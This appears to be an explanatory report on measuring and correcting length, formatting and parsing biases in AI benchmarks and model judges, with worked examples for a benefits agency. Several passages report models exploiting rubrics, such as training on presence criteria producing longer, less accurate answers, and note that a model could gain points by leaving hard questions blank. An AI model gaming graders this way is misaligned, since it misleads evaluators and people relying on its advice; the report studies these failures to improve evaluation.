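Norman and colleagues used 2,391 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, to calculate the correlation between the difference in answer length and the judge's verdict. All 21 correlations were below 0.011, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Better models can't explain the gap, because all five of Soumik's judges are also among the 21. Llama 3.3 70B has the highest score in Soumik's test but a correlation of only 0.001 in Norman and colleagues' data. The gap more likely arose because the studies measured different things. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer may also be better or worse, which can hide a bias. For example, suppose 50 of 100 pairs are equal in quality, and the judge picks the longer answer in 35 of those 50, which is a strong bias. In the other 50 pairs it always picks the better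 answer, which is the longer one in only 15. Longer answers then win exactly 50 of the 100 comparisons, and the judge looks unbiased.

Padded pairs avoid this problem if the padding works, but Soumik's often didn't. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the model that wrote the answers shortened them instead of lengthening them. Soumik first scored every pair as if the padding had worked and concluded that all five judges preferred shorter answers, which the paper's abstract still reports. Scoring by actual length reversed the result for three of the judges.

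The scores depend heavily on those 16 pairs, in which the longer answer was the original and not a padded version. If the judges' verdicts didn't change between the two analyses, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro must have picked the longer answer in all 16. Across the other 34 pairs, their scores would be only about +0.18 and +0.12, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's would be slightly negative. So Soumik's evidence that these judges reward padding is much weaker than it looks from the main figures.

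The judge's prompt can matter too. When Soumik told GPT-4o to reason step by step before deciding, its score for the same pairs rose from −0.04 to +0.26. Norman and colleagues used one prompt throughout and turned off or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason before they answer. They recommend that people who validate judges stop treating length bias as a main concern in standard comparisons. But they warn that their result may not hold for other prompts or tasks, so an agency that used a different prompt couldn't rely on that result.

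The agency can test its judge with the exact prompt it plans to use. It takes 200 answers, has someone lengthen each without adding facts, and checks the content and word count. It then shows the judge each pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. If forced to choose one answer in each pair, a judge with no preference for length would usually pick the longer one between 86 and 114 times. A judge that picks the longer answer 60% of the time would fall outside that range in about four out of five tests. With 50 pairs, the agency would detect the same bias only about a quarter of the time.

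### Formatting and model judges

Soumik found a stronger preference for formatting than for length. The judges compared the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, in both orders. On the same scale as before, the preference for Markdown ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the Markdown version every time in mathematics but had no overall preference in creative writing.

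The judges' preference for Markdown could be good judgment, since lists and headings often make a technical answer easier to read. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges picked it between 73% and 97% of the time. With just 60 human choices, the true human figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 70%. This suggests that the judges near 97% favored Markdown more than people do, but there is little evidence that the one at 73% did.

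If a benchmark isn't meant to measure formatting, the simplest solution is to convert all the answers to plain text before giving them to the judge. Changing the judge's prompt is less reliable. Telling the judge to reason step by step lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49, but the same instruction made GPT-4o favour longer answers. A tester who changes the prompt to fix either the length or the formatting bias should therefore retest for both.

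Plain text would be the wrong choice if the agency's assistant will show people numbered steps on a screen. A tenant may find a list easier to follow than a paragraph, in which case the formatting is part of the quality of the advice. The agency could show both versions to some users and see which helps them do the right thing.

### When a longer answer is better

The same problem arises with length. An answer that tells the tenant to report the lodger's rent and to check whether her tenancy agreement allows lodgers is longer and better than one that covers only the first point. If the judge prefers it for the extra advice, a correction for length may remove credit the assistant deserved.

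The regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of useful content that comes with it. In the earlier example, two models had a model term of zero, and the longer answer won 65% of the time before correction and 50% after. The calculation would be the same if the longer answers had won because they contained more useful facts, provided that those facts always came with extra length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a written explanation in a reasoning question, which can make an answer both longer and better.

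*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) splits the win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information, which depends on length. In the paper's experiments, length affected the judges' choices through the amount of information. This only partly supports the objection, because a longer answer can add information the reader doesn't need, such as the history of housing benefit in the tenant's case.

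Scale AI's results show how a correction can go too far. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, so Scale AI's regression controls for loading time. But models that reason before answering are slower, and the reasoning can improve the answer. When the regression controlled for loading time alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh. Some of that drop may come from removing a bias towards slow answers and some from penalising the model for reasoning, but the votes aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

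Whether extra length is useful also depends on the question. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) chose 304 prompts for which a short answer is clearly enough, such as a request for a country's capital or a one-line computer command. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient, then counted how many extra characters a model used. Typical excess length varied by a factor of ten or more across 76 models. The agency could do the same for its simplest questions and report the excess as a separate figure. This would identify long-winded assistants without marking down full answers to difficult questions.

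Another option is to compare answers of similar length. AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval by Hu and colleagues, matches each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. This requires no regression, so developers have no length coefficient to manipulate. But the reference answers have to be equally good for their length, or the comparison will favour some lengths over others. Matching also removes any penalty for rambling, because a 400-word answer to a simple question is compared with a 400-word reference.

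Randomising answer length gives the clearest evidence, and Li and colleagues hoped to run such trials on Chatbot Arena. The agency could prepare three versions of an assistant's answer to each open question: a short one, the same answer with padding, and a fuller one with extra facts that an adviser has confirmed are useful. The padded and fuller versions should be the same length. For each question, the agency would choose one version at random and have the judge compare it with the rival assistant's answer. The judge is rewarding length itself if the padded versions win more often than the short ones, and content if the fuller versions win more often than the padded ones.

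With 200 questions, each version would get only about 67 comparisons, so the agency could detect only differences of roughly 17 percentage points or more. Showing the judge all three versions for every question would make the test more sensitive but triple the cost, which is usually still small with a model judge.

If the padded versions do no better than the short ones, the agency has little reason to correct the 58% win rate for length. If they do much better, it should first repeat the test with another judge or prompt. If they still do much better, it should correct the win rate statistically and publish the raw rate beside the corrected one, because the difference between the two may reflect useful advice as well as bias.

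## Longer answers in benchmarks graded by rubric

A judge grading with a rubric checks one answer at a time rather than comparing two. A longer answer can still score higher because of what the criteria require.

Most criteria are presence criteria, which award points for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a contact address. Absence criteria check that an answer avoids something, such as a false statement or a needless step. Each extra sentence gives an answer another chance to meet a presence criterion, and the answer loses points for a wrong sentence only if an absence criterion covers that error.

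In the invented example, suppose the agency's rubric for the lodger question has ten presence criteria worth one point each. One assistant answers in 600 characters and meets seven of them. Another takes 1,800 characters and meets nine, because it also gives the office's phone number and suggests keeping a written record. But it wrongly tells the tenant that she has three months to report the rent, when she has one, and that she needn't report a lodger who is a relative. No criterion mentions deadlines or relatives. The short answer gets 70% and the long one 90%, although a tenant who followed the long one could end up owing money. The judge applied every criterion correctly, so a better judge would give the same scores.

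### What happens when a model trains on presence criteria

Besides the weak grader discussed earlier, Mahmoud and colleagues studied what goes wrong with a good one. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the points and absence criteria 8.6%. They then tracked a small model during training on such rubrics with the stronger of their two graders. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Weighted by points, the share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

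To see whether length and score were correlated, the researchers compared the model's answers to the same prompt at eight stages of training. Length had a correlation of +0.525 with meeting presence criteria and −0.005 with meeting absence criteria.

Three judge models rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. After training, the average rating fell from 4.85 to 4.00 for factual correctness and from 5.71 to 2.80 for conciseness, but rose from 4.56 to 5.63 for completeness. The judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

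Answers that met more presence criteria also contained more incorrect claims, but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims. This suggests that the model mostly added errors by making more claims, as in the lodger example. But the evidence is correlational, and the accuracy ratings came from models, not doctors. The same trained model also gave longer and less accurate answers on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

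Training on rubrics doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model's answers averaged 683 tokens before training on health rubrics and 364 after. The researchers warn that a model that writes short answers can still exploit the rubric in other ways, so a designer can't use length alone to decide whether a rubric is safe.

### Why longer answers can score higher without a length bias

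As in head-to-head comparisons, a correlation between length and score doesn't prove that the judge rewards length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six combinations of model and effort level then graded all the answers. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, and each judge's median correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74.

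Yet the model that wrote more did not score much higher overall. Sonnet 5's answers were about 2.3 times as long as Luna's (roughly 520 characters against 230), but Sonnet 5 averaged 0.875 of full marks and Luna 0.868. Luna's scores rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with more reasoning effort, while its answers stayed about the same length.

Lin's explanation is that length is a proxy for completeness among answers to the same question. Suppose one writer uses 60 characters per fact and another uses 140. For either writer, an answer with five facts is longer than one with three and deserves a higher score. But if both writers state five facts, the second writer's answer is more than twice as long and should earn no more.

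This is plausible, but a comparison of two models can't rule out a length bias. If Sonnet 5's answers deserved 0.80 and the judges added 0.075 for length, the averages would be the same. Lin's correlations also use ranks, so a tiny gain counts as much as a large one, while an average reflects the size of each gain. Longer answers could score slightly higher on most questions and much lower on a few, and still have the same average as shorter ones.

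Lin had no human markers, but agreement with them wouldn't have settled the question, because people may favour length too. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B's scores followed essay length less closely than human markers' scores did. On another set of essays, a model's scores followed length somewhat more closely than people's scores did.

A designer should therefore change answers in known ways and measure how the score moves. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes such a test on 300 clinical cases, using an ordinary summed rubric. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by about one point, which is roughly the noise level. Naming an extra item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed the score by only 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered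 it by only 0.9.

The agency could reuse the short, padded and fuller answers from its head-to-head test. It could also make two edited copies of each short answer, one with a false statement added and one with the key advice removed. Under the rubric, padding should leave the score unchanged, useful facts should raise it, and both edits should lower it. If padding raises the score, the judge is probably misapplying the criteria. If the false statement doesn't lower it, the agency should check whether any criterion covers that error before it blames the judge.

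### How OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores

OpenAI reports HealthBench scores that it has adjusted for length. The raw score is the usual share of the available rubric points, less any points subtracted for harmful content. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 gives the adjustment, which on a scale of 0 to 100 is

$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{raw score}-p\times\frac{L-2000}{500}$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer in characters and $p$ is the penalty for each extra 500 characters. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains them. The penalty is 2.99 points for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing an assistant for clinicians.

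The table gives the results for six OpenAI models, with the average answer length in characters.

| Model | HealthBench: raw | Length | Adjusted | Professional: raw | Length | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 3,400 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 |
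| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |

On HealthBench, the adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from the highest score to the lowest, and GPT-5.6 Sol from the lowest to the second highest. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score both before and after adjustment.

OpenAI set the penalties by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measuring how much the score rose with length, according to its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5. This avoids the problem of comparing different writers. But like the regression for win rates, the penalty removes some credit for useful facts.

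The penalty depends heavily on the criteria. It is 3.92 points for HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, but only 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. The Consensus criteria are ones that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Models gain little on these criteria by writing more, perhaps partly because OpenAI's models already score about 95 on them and have little room to improve.

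The 2,000-character reference length doesn't affect the ranking. Raising it to 3,000 would add about six points to every model's HealthBench score. If the agency applied a pass mark to adjusted scores, changing the reference length could turn a fail into a pass.

An empty answer to a HealthBench Hard question would also gain 15.7 points under the formula, unless a criterion penalised the omission. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses HealthBench Professional, describes adjusting each answer's score before averaging and limiting only the final average to the permitted range. A model could therefore gain points by leaving blank the questions it was likely to fail.

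The adjustment can also reverse comparisons between different companies' models. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the medical model KMed-31B scored 41.9 on HealthBench Hard without using extended reasoning, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 38.6 and Claude Opus 5 at 38.3. After adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.2, Claude Opus 5 scored 32.0 and KMed-31B scored 25.3. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged about 1,700.

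OpenAI estimated the penalty from its own models, and the KMed researchers used a different judge, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A more reliable check is to find the penalty at which the two models would tie. KMed-31B led GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.3 points with answers about 2,450 characters longer, so any penalty above 0.7 points per 500 characters would put it behind. OpenAI's figure is more than five times that, so KMed-31B would still fall behind even if OpenAI's penalty were several times too high for these models.

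Adjusted scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the test. OpenAI changed its implementation of HealthBench by April 2026 and recalculated older models' scores. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results because of a misconfiguration.

### Estimating the penalty from concise and detailed answers

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, give enough detail to show how uncertain a length penalty can be. They tested ten systems in Chinese on questions about written clinical scenarios and real laboratory reports. To estimate the penalty, they had two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, each write a concise, an ordinary and a detailed answer to every question in a third of the set. The detailed answers were typically three to four times as long as the concise ones.

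On a scale of 0 to 100, scores rose by 4.2 to 7.9 points per 1,000 characters, depending on the model and the type of question. The average was 5.8, which Zhao and colleagues used for all ten systems. That is 2.9 points per 500 characters, compared with 2.99 for HealthBench, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than a letter of the alphabet.

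Their formula for an answer without a safety-critical error is

$$\text{adjusted score}=\max\big(0,\;S-5.8\times(L-L_0)/1000\big)$$

where $S$ is the raw score and $L_0$ is the reference length. They set $L_0$ at the median length of the ten systems' ordinary answers, which was 1,151 characters for the written scenarios and 1,730 for the laboratory reports. An answer with a safety-critical error gets zero, however short or complete it is. OpenAI's adjustment has no such rule.

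The ranking on laboratory reports didn't change after adjustment. On the written scenarios, Kimi-K3 replaced Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro in second place, as Kimi-K3's score rose from 44.2 to 45.6 and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro's dropped from 45.3 to 40.7.

A shared penalty can be wrong for individual models. On the written scenarios, 1,000 extra characters raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 7.9 points and Qwen3.8-Max's by 4.2, though the margins of error overlap slightly, so some of this difference could be chance. For the same added length, the average penalty would take about two points too few from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about one and a half too many from Qwen3.8-Max. Nobody measured the effect for the other eight systems, which could differ by more. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis, which checks whether the conclusions depend on length, and don't claim to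 have removed its influence.

The agency could estimate its own penalty in the same way, using the assistants it is considering. Advisers should also count the useful facts and errors in a sample of the concise and detailed answers. If the detailed answers score higher and contain more useful facts, they may deserve much of the gain.

### Choosing a remedy

A length limit is the easiest remedy to explain. The agency could tell every assistant to answer in at most 1,000 characters, so that the wordier one would have to choose what mattered most. But a tenant with a complicated claim may need a longer answer, and an assistant may still pad its answers to simple questions up to the limit. If the agency cut off long answers without warning, it could also remove essential advice near the end.

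Shortening an answer doesn't necessarily make it better. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a summed rubric roughly halved a model's score on physicians' criteria, and making its answers 42% shorter did not bring the score back up.

A length penalty still lets assistants write more when the extra content is worth it. In the lodger example, HealthBench's penalty of 2.99 points per 500 characters would take 7.2 more points off the long answer than the short one, which isn't enough to close a gap of 20. Closing it would take a penalty of 8.3 points, and an equally long answer that made nine correct points and no errors would lose just as much. Penalties can also do harm when used in training. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, one made answers shorter but less accurate.

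Criteria for errors and padding address the cause more directly. If the agency took one point off for each false statement, the two lodger answers would tie at 70%. If it took off two points, the long answer would fall to 50%. The agency would have to decide how much harm an error does, but the deduction would no longer depend on length.

The main risk is that nobody can list every possible error in advance. A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" depends on what the judge knows, so the judge should have a verified answer to check against. When Lin removed the official answers as well as the detailed criteria from 12 questions, scores rose by 7.4 percentage points and agreement between judges fell from 0.89 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement.

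The agency should also deduct points for errors rather than award points for avoiding them, because an assistant that says almost nothing avoids most errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues rescored HealthBench to give credit for avoided errors, the untrained model's score rose from 21.2% to 47.4% without any change in its answers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes putting related criteria into groups. An answer gets a group's points only if it meets all of the group's criteria and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. Under this scoring, recommending an unnecessary high-risk test lowered the score by 5.8 points. A model trained with grouped scoring scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 when trained on the usual sum, but this was still well below the untrained model's score. Grouping also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes, because one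 wrong decision can lose an answer all of a group's points.

The agency could instead leave the rubric score alone and report length separately. It would publish 70% and 600 characters for one lodger answer, and 90% and 1,800 characters for the other. This doesn't require a formula for how many facts a longer answer should contain. But people may look only at the first number, and a character count favours answers that are too short to be useful. Advisers could instead rate how much of each answer is unnecessary, though this would cost more and the advisers might disagree with each other.

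The agency's best choice is to deduct points for errors in the main score and report length beside it. An error that could cause a tenant to lose her home or benefits should reduce the whole answer's score to zero, as safety-critical errors do in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark. The agency can then calculate the length penalty at which its two leading assistants would tie. If its own estimate of the penalty is close to that figure, advisers should read both assistants' answers before the agency chooses between them.

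## Prompt format and misread answers

Answer length hardly matters on the agency's 500 four-option questions, but format does. A new layout or a different order of options may lead an assistant to pick another letter, or the parser (the program that extracts the answer) may misread a letter that hasn't changed.

The agency needs to know which of these has happened. If the layout changed the assistant's choice, tenants who phrase their questions differently may also get different advice. If the parser misread the answer, only the benchmark needs fixing. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, using two kinds of test. In one, they scored the same saved answers in different ways, so any change in the score came from the scoring. In the other, they changed the prompt or the model's settings and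 collected new answers. New answers can differ in style as well as content, so the agency should check its parser before attributing a change in score to the assistant.

### How much the layout changes the answer

Changing a prompt's formatting or the labels attached to answer options can alter a model's output. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (Chen and Li, 2026) cites two 2024 studies of these effects, one by Sclar and colleagues on formatting and one by Zheng and colleagues on option labels. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that strict answer matching can mix real mistakes with formatting failures. If so, some of the sensitivity that researchers had measured came from their scoring.

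Recent models are still sensitive to prompt format, though some of the evidence may also reflect misread answers. Berriche and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a task about identifying hackers' techniques. They tried a plain prompt, one with worked examples and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The typical model's score varied by 7 percentage points across the three, and the largest difference was 40. But the parser read only the last line of each response. A model got no credit if it named the right techniques in its reasoning but left them out of the last line, so misreading may account for some of the 40-point difference.

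Another of their examples is clearly a fault in the prompt. SecEval, one of the eight benchmarks, tells models to "select the correct answers", but the wording of some questions suggests that only one is correct. The eight models that gave readable answers chose a single option on 10.1% to 33.0% of the 927 questions with several correct answers. SecEval gives no partial credit, so each of those responses scored zero. Some of the models may have missed the other answers, but the conflicting instructions make it impossible to know how many.

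A prompt can also change how much a model reasons before it answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained several models to reason in Greek and found that all 12 trained versions did worse than the original on commonsense questions, by about 3.0 points. When they repeated 300 of those questions and asked for only a letter, the trained models scored 1.7 points higher than the original. On logic questions with three possible answers, the letter-only prompt lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Because a letter-only prompt changes more than the layout, a tester who compares layouts should keep the amount of reasoning the same.

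### Testing several layouts and shuffling the options

In the invented example, the agency writes five versions of its prompt. They vary in whether the instructions come before or after the question and whether the options are labelled with letters or numbers, but all ask for the same brief reasoning. One assistant gets 455, 452, 447, 441 and 458 of the 500 questions right. Its average is 450.6, just above the pass mark of 450, but it passes with only three of the five versions. If the agency had written only one prompt, the choice between letters and numbers could have determined whether staff kept reviewing the answers.

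Some of this spread would appear even with an unchanged prompt, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. The agency should therefore run one version five times. If each pair of those runs differs on about 3% of the questions, the best and worst of the five would rarely be more than about 11 questions apart by chance. A gap of 17 suggests that the layout affects this assistant's score.

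The agency should publish the average, lowest and highest scores, and decide beforehand which of them has to reach 450. Requiring the lowest score to pass would be more cautious. But the lowest score tends to fall as the agency adds versions, so the agency would also have to fix the number of versions in advance.

Option order needs a separate test. Suppose an assistant knows 440 of the answers and picks the first option whenever it doesn't know. If the right answer comes first in 24 of the other 60 questions, the assistant scores 464 and passes. If it comes first in six, the assistant scores 446 and fails.

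To remove this luck, the agency can ask each question four times, moving every option along one place each time, so that the right answer appears once in each position. The assistant would then average 455. It would also pick the first option more than 25% of the time, which would reveal the habit. If the agency counted a question only when the assistant got it right in all four positions, the score would be 440, the number it can answer without guessing. The answer key has to move with the options, and someone will need to rewrite options such as "both A and B" before they are moved.

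### API scores and chatbot scores

Even an identically worded question can get different answers depending on how it reaches the model. Researchers often run benchmarks through an API, which lets software send questions directly to a model, while most of the public uses a website or an app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the two routes for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They sent the same questions from nine benchmarks by both routes, five times each, and started a new chat for every question.

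The API scores were 3.4 points higher than the chatbot scores on average, but some gaps were much larger. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19.0 points higher through the API on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. Repeated API runs also agreed slightly more often, on 96.9% of questions compared with 94.8% for the chatbots.

The rankings only partly carried over from the API to the chatbots, with an average correlation of 0.52. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. A buyer choosing between systems with similar API scores therefore has little reason to expect the same order among the chatbots.

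Misread answers probably explain very little of the gap. Wang and colleagues used the same extraction process for both routes, and it found an answer in 99.9% of responses. They also checked 1,280 answers by hand, mostly ones the process had marked wrong or unreadable, and agreed with it on 98.7%. Part of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models, which is harder to rule out because the companies don't disclose exactly which version of a model runs behind a chatbot.

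Chatbots also add hidden instructions to each conversation. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated approximations of these instructions to the API prompts, the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore which route scored higher, and they cover only five of the systems. An outside tester can't easily make an API behave like the chatbot.

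On the agency's test, 3.4 points would be 17 questions. The agency's claim is about an assistant set up as it would be deployed, so the agency should send the questions through the page the public will use.

### A scoring error that looked like a discovery

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) studied whether a model can recover when the conversation already contains a wrong answer. In a side test with a small model and artificial questions, they compared 400 responses given without a hint with 400 given after a wrong hint. The parser marked 154 of the responses without a hint correct and none of the responses after a wrong hint. The wrong hint seemed to have cut accuracy from 38.5% to zero, the kind of effect they were looking for.

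Pagadala and colleagues then read the responses. Every one that the parser had marked wrong contained the correct answer, followed by a short marker in square brackets that identified the source. The prompt had asked for this marker, but the parser treated it as part of the answer, so the text didn't match the key. When they deleted the marker and ran the same parser again, all 800 responses were correct, which showed that the hint had not led the model to any wrong answers.

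The hint had changed the model's formatting, though. The parser rejected 246 of the 400 responses without a hint, so the model must have added the marker to that many, and it must have added the marker to all 400 responses with a hint. If it had added the marker equally often in both groups, both scores would have been too low but equal. The false effect appeared because the parser's error rate depended on the condition the researchers were testing.

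A score of zero is suspicious enough to make someone look at the responses. If the hint had instead raised the share of responses with a marker from 61.5% to 75%, accuracy would have appeared to fall from 38.5% to 25%. That result is believable and could easily have gone unchecked.

The same problem can distort comparisons between models, because they format their answers differently. RedSage-Bench, another of the benchmarks in the cybersecurity audit, reports several scores for the same responses without specifying which is official. Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in cybersecurity, scored 0.3% under exact match, which allows no text beyond the expected answer, and 80.0% under prefix match, which checks only how the response begins.

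The higher figure may not be the right one. In the lodger question, an assistant might correctly write "A tenant should tell the benefits office first", which is option B, but a careless prefix match would read the first word as option A.

Sometimes a model's answer never reaches the parser. SecEval allowed five tokens per response, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The benchmark still reported a score of 0.3%, because the parser found a few matching letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. On RedSage-Bench, the software stopped each response at its first line break, which came while Qwen3.6 was still reasoning and had not yet answered. Letting the model finish and removing its reasoning before extracting the answer raised its score by 85.9 points.

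### Checking for misread answers

The parser should look first for the answer line specified in the prompt. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked models to end with "The answer is" and a letter, but their scorer searched the whole response and took the last option mentioned. An assistant that chose B in the lodger question and then explained why C was a later step would have been marked as choosing C. This penalised models that explained their answers, and in one test it gave a trained model a false lead of 29.8 points over the original. Checking the specified line first removed that lead.

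The parser should ignore formatting that doesn't change the answer when it looks for that line. In Pagadala and colleagues' main search experiments, the scorer rejected 23 responses from a model called Nemotron because the answer line was in bold. If the line is missing, the parser can search the rest of the response, but it should record that it did so.

The agency should then report the share of unreadable answers for each assistant and keep those answers in the total. Otherwise an assistant can score well on the basis of very few readable answers. On one CTI-Bench task in the cybersecurity audit, the parser could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses. Both were correct, and the benchmark left out the other 998, so the reported score was 100%. Counting all 1,000 gives 0.2%. Neither figure describes the model well, since it scored 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues used a standard prompt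 and a better extraction method.

Suppose one of the agency's assistants gives 442 right answers, 43 wrong ones and 15 that the parser can't read. Its score is 88.4% if all 15 count as wrong and 91.4% if all 15 are right. Leaving them out would give 91.1%, and the assistant would pass without anybody having read them. The pass mark lies between the lowest and highest possible scores, so staff should read all 15.

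Accuracy among the readable answers is a useful extra figure, but it can mislead on its own. One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's trained models scored 83.3% in mathematics, compared with 92.9% for the original. Among responses that included the requested line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%, which suggests that formatting caused most of the gap. But the trained model left the line out of 18.2% of its mathematics responses, and it may have done so more often on hard questions. If so, its accuracy among the readable responses would overstate its ability.

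A sudden change in the share of unreadable answers can also expose a mistake in the setup. Kirouane and Petrocheilos reran a model that had left out the answer line 24% of the time, and this time it did so in only 1.1% of cases. They traced the difference to a default setting that had turned off the model's reasoning. The new scores looked plausible, so without the earlier figure they might have published results for the wrong condition.

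Even a low share of unreadable answers doesn't prove that the scoring works, because a parser can find an answer and then fail to match it to the key. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) compared pattern-matching scorers with a model judge across 36 models and 15 benchmarks. The judge agreed with 97.5% of a sample of 3,212 human verdicts. On multiple-choice questions, pattern matching understated the accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by 23.8 points. Unreadable answers accounted for 0.5 of those points and failed matches for the other 23.3. The model dropped about 18 places in the ranking as a result.

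For this reason, somebody has to read a sample of the answers that the parser marked wrong. An assistant near the agency's pass mark has only about 50 of these, so staff can read them all. They should write down the letter that the assistant chose before they see the key, because people who know the right answer may be tempted to read it into a vague response. Pagadala and colleagues had an AI system review 12 answers that their scorer had rejected, and it judged that six were correct numbers with a unit or description attached, such as "115 students". The review wasn't blind and took place after the results were known, so they left the original scores unchanged.

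Staff should also read some of the answers marked right. Greek uses a comma for decimals and a full stop for thousands, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their scorer followed the English convention. It read 114.200, the Greek form of 114,200, as 114.2 and marked it wrong. It also turned "3,5" (three and a half) into 35, which could make a wrong answer look right. The first error affected only five of 1,100 mathematics answers. The agency works in several countries, so any item with a sum of money could have the same problem.

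The last check is to score the saved responses again with a second parser. Chen and Li did this for a fact-checking test in which they asked a small Llama model for either a letter code or a written label. On one dataset, at least one response was invalid in 13.97% of pairs with codes and 8.16% with labels. Their second parser accepted any unambiguous variant of an answer and didn't use the answer key. A parser that used the key could end up accepting variants of only the correct answer. The main findings on that dataset hardly changed, so the invalid answers had not caused them.

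Rescoring did change the result on the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the contest's 14 tasks, most of which required a list of answers. Their scorer compared each list with the key line by line, so one extra line could cause every later answer to be marked wrong. They then added light parsing, which removed item labels and repaired lists written on a single line. The table gives scores out of 100 that combine exact and partial matches, and the share of tasks that each model answered in the right line format before parsing.

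| Model | Right format before parsing | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.9% | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.9% | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 71.4% | 30.5 | 45.0 |

The first three models had the same format rate, but parsing added about 14 points for one, 7 for another and nothing for the third, so the format rate alone would not have shown which models were losing marks. Parsing also moved Gemini ahead of GPT 5.6 Sol. Sánchez and colleagues sent the two models with the highest parsed scores to the olympiad's human jury, so Gemini took the place that GPT 5.6 Sol would have had under the original scoring. The jury gave Gemini's answers a score equivalent to a silver medal.

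With so few tasks, one misread list can lower a score by several points. The effect would usually be smaller on a test of 500 questions. The contest team developed its parser on an earlier set of linguistics problems, which reduces the risk of tuning it to the final test.

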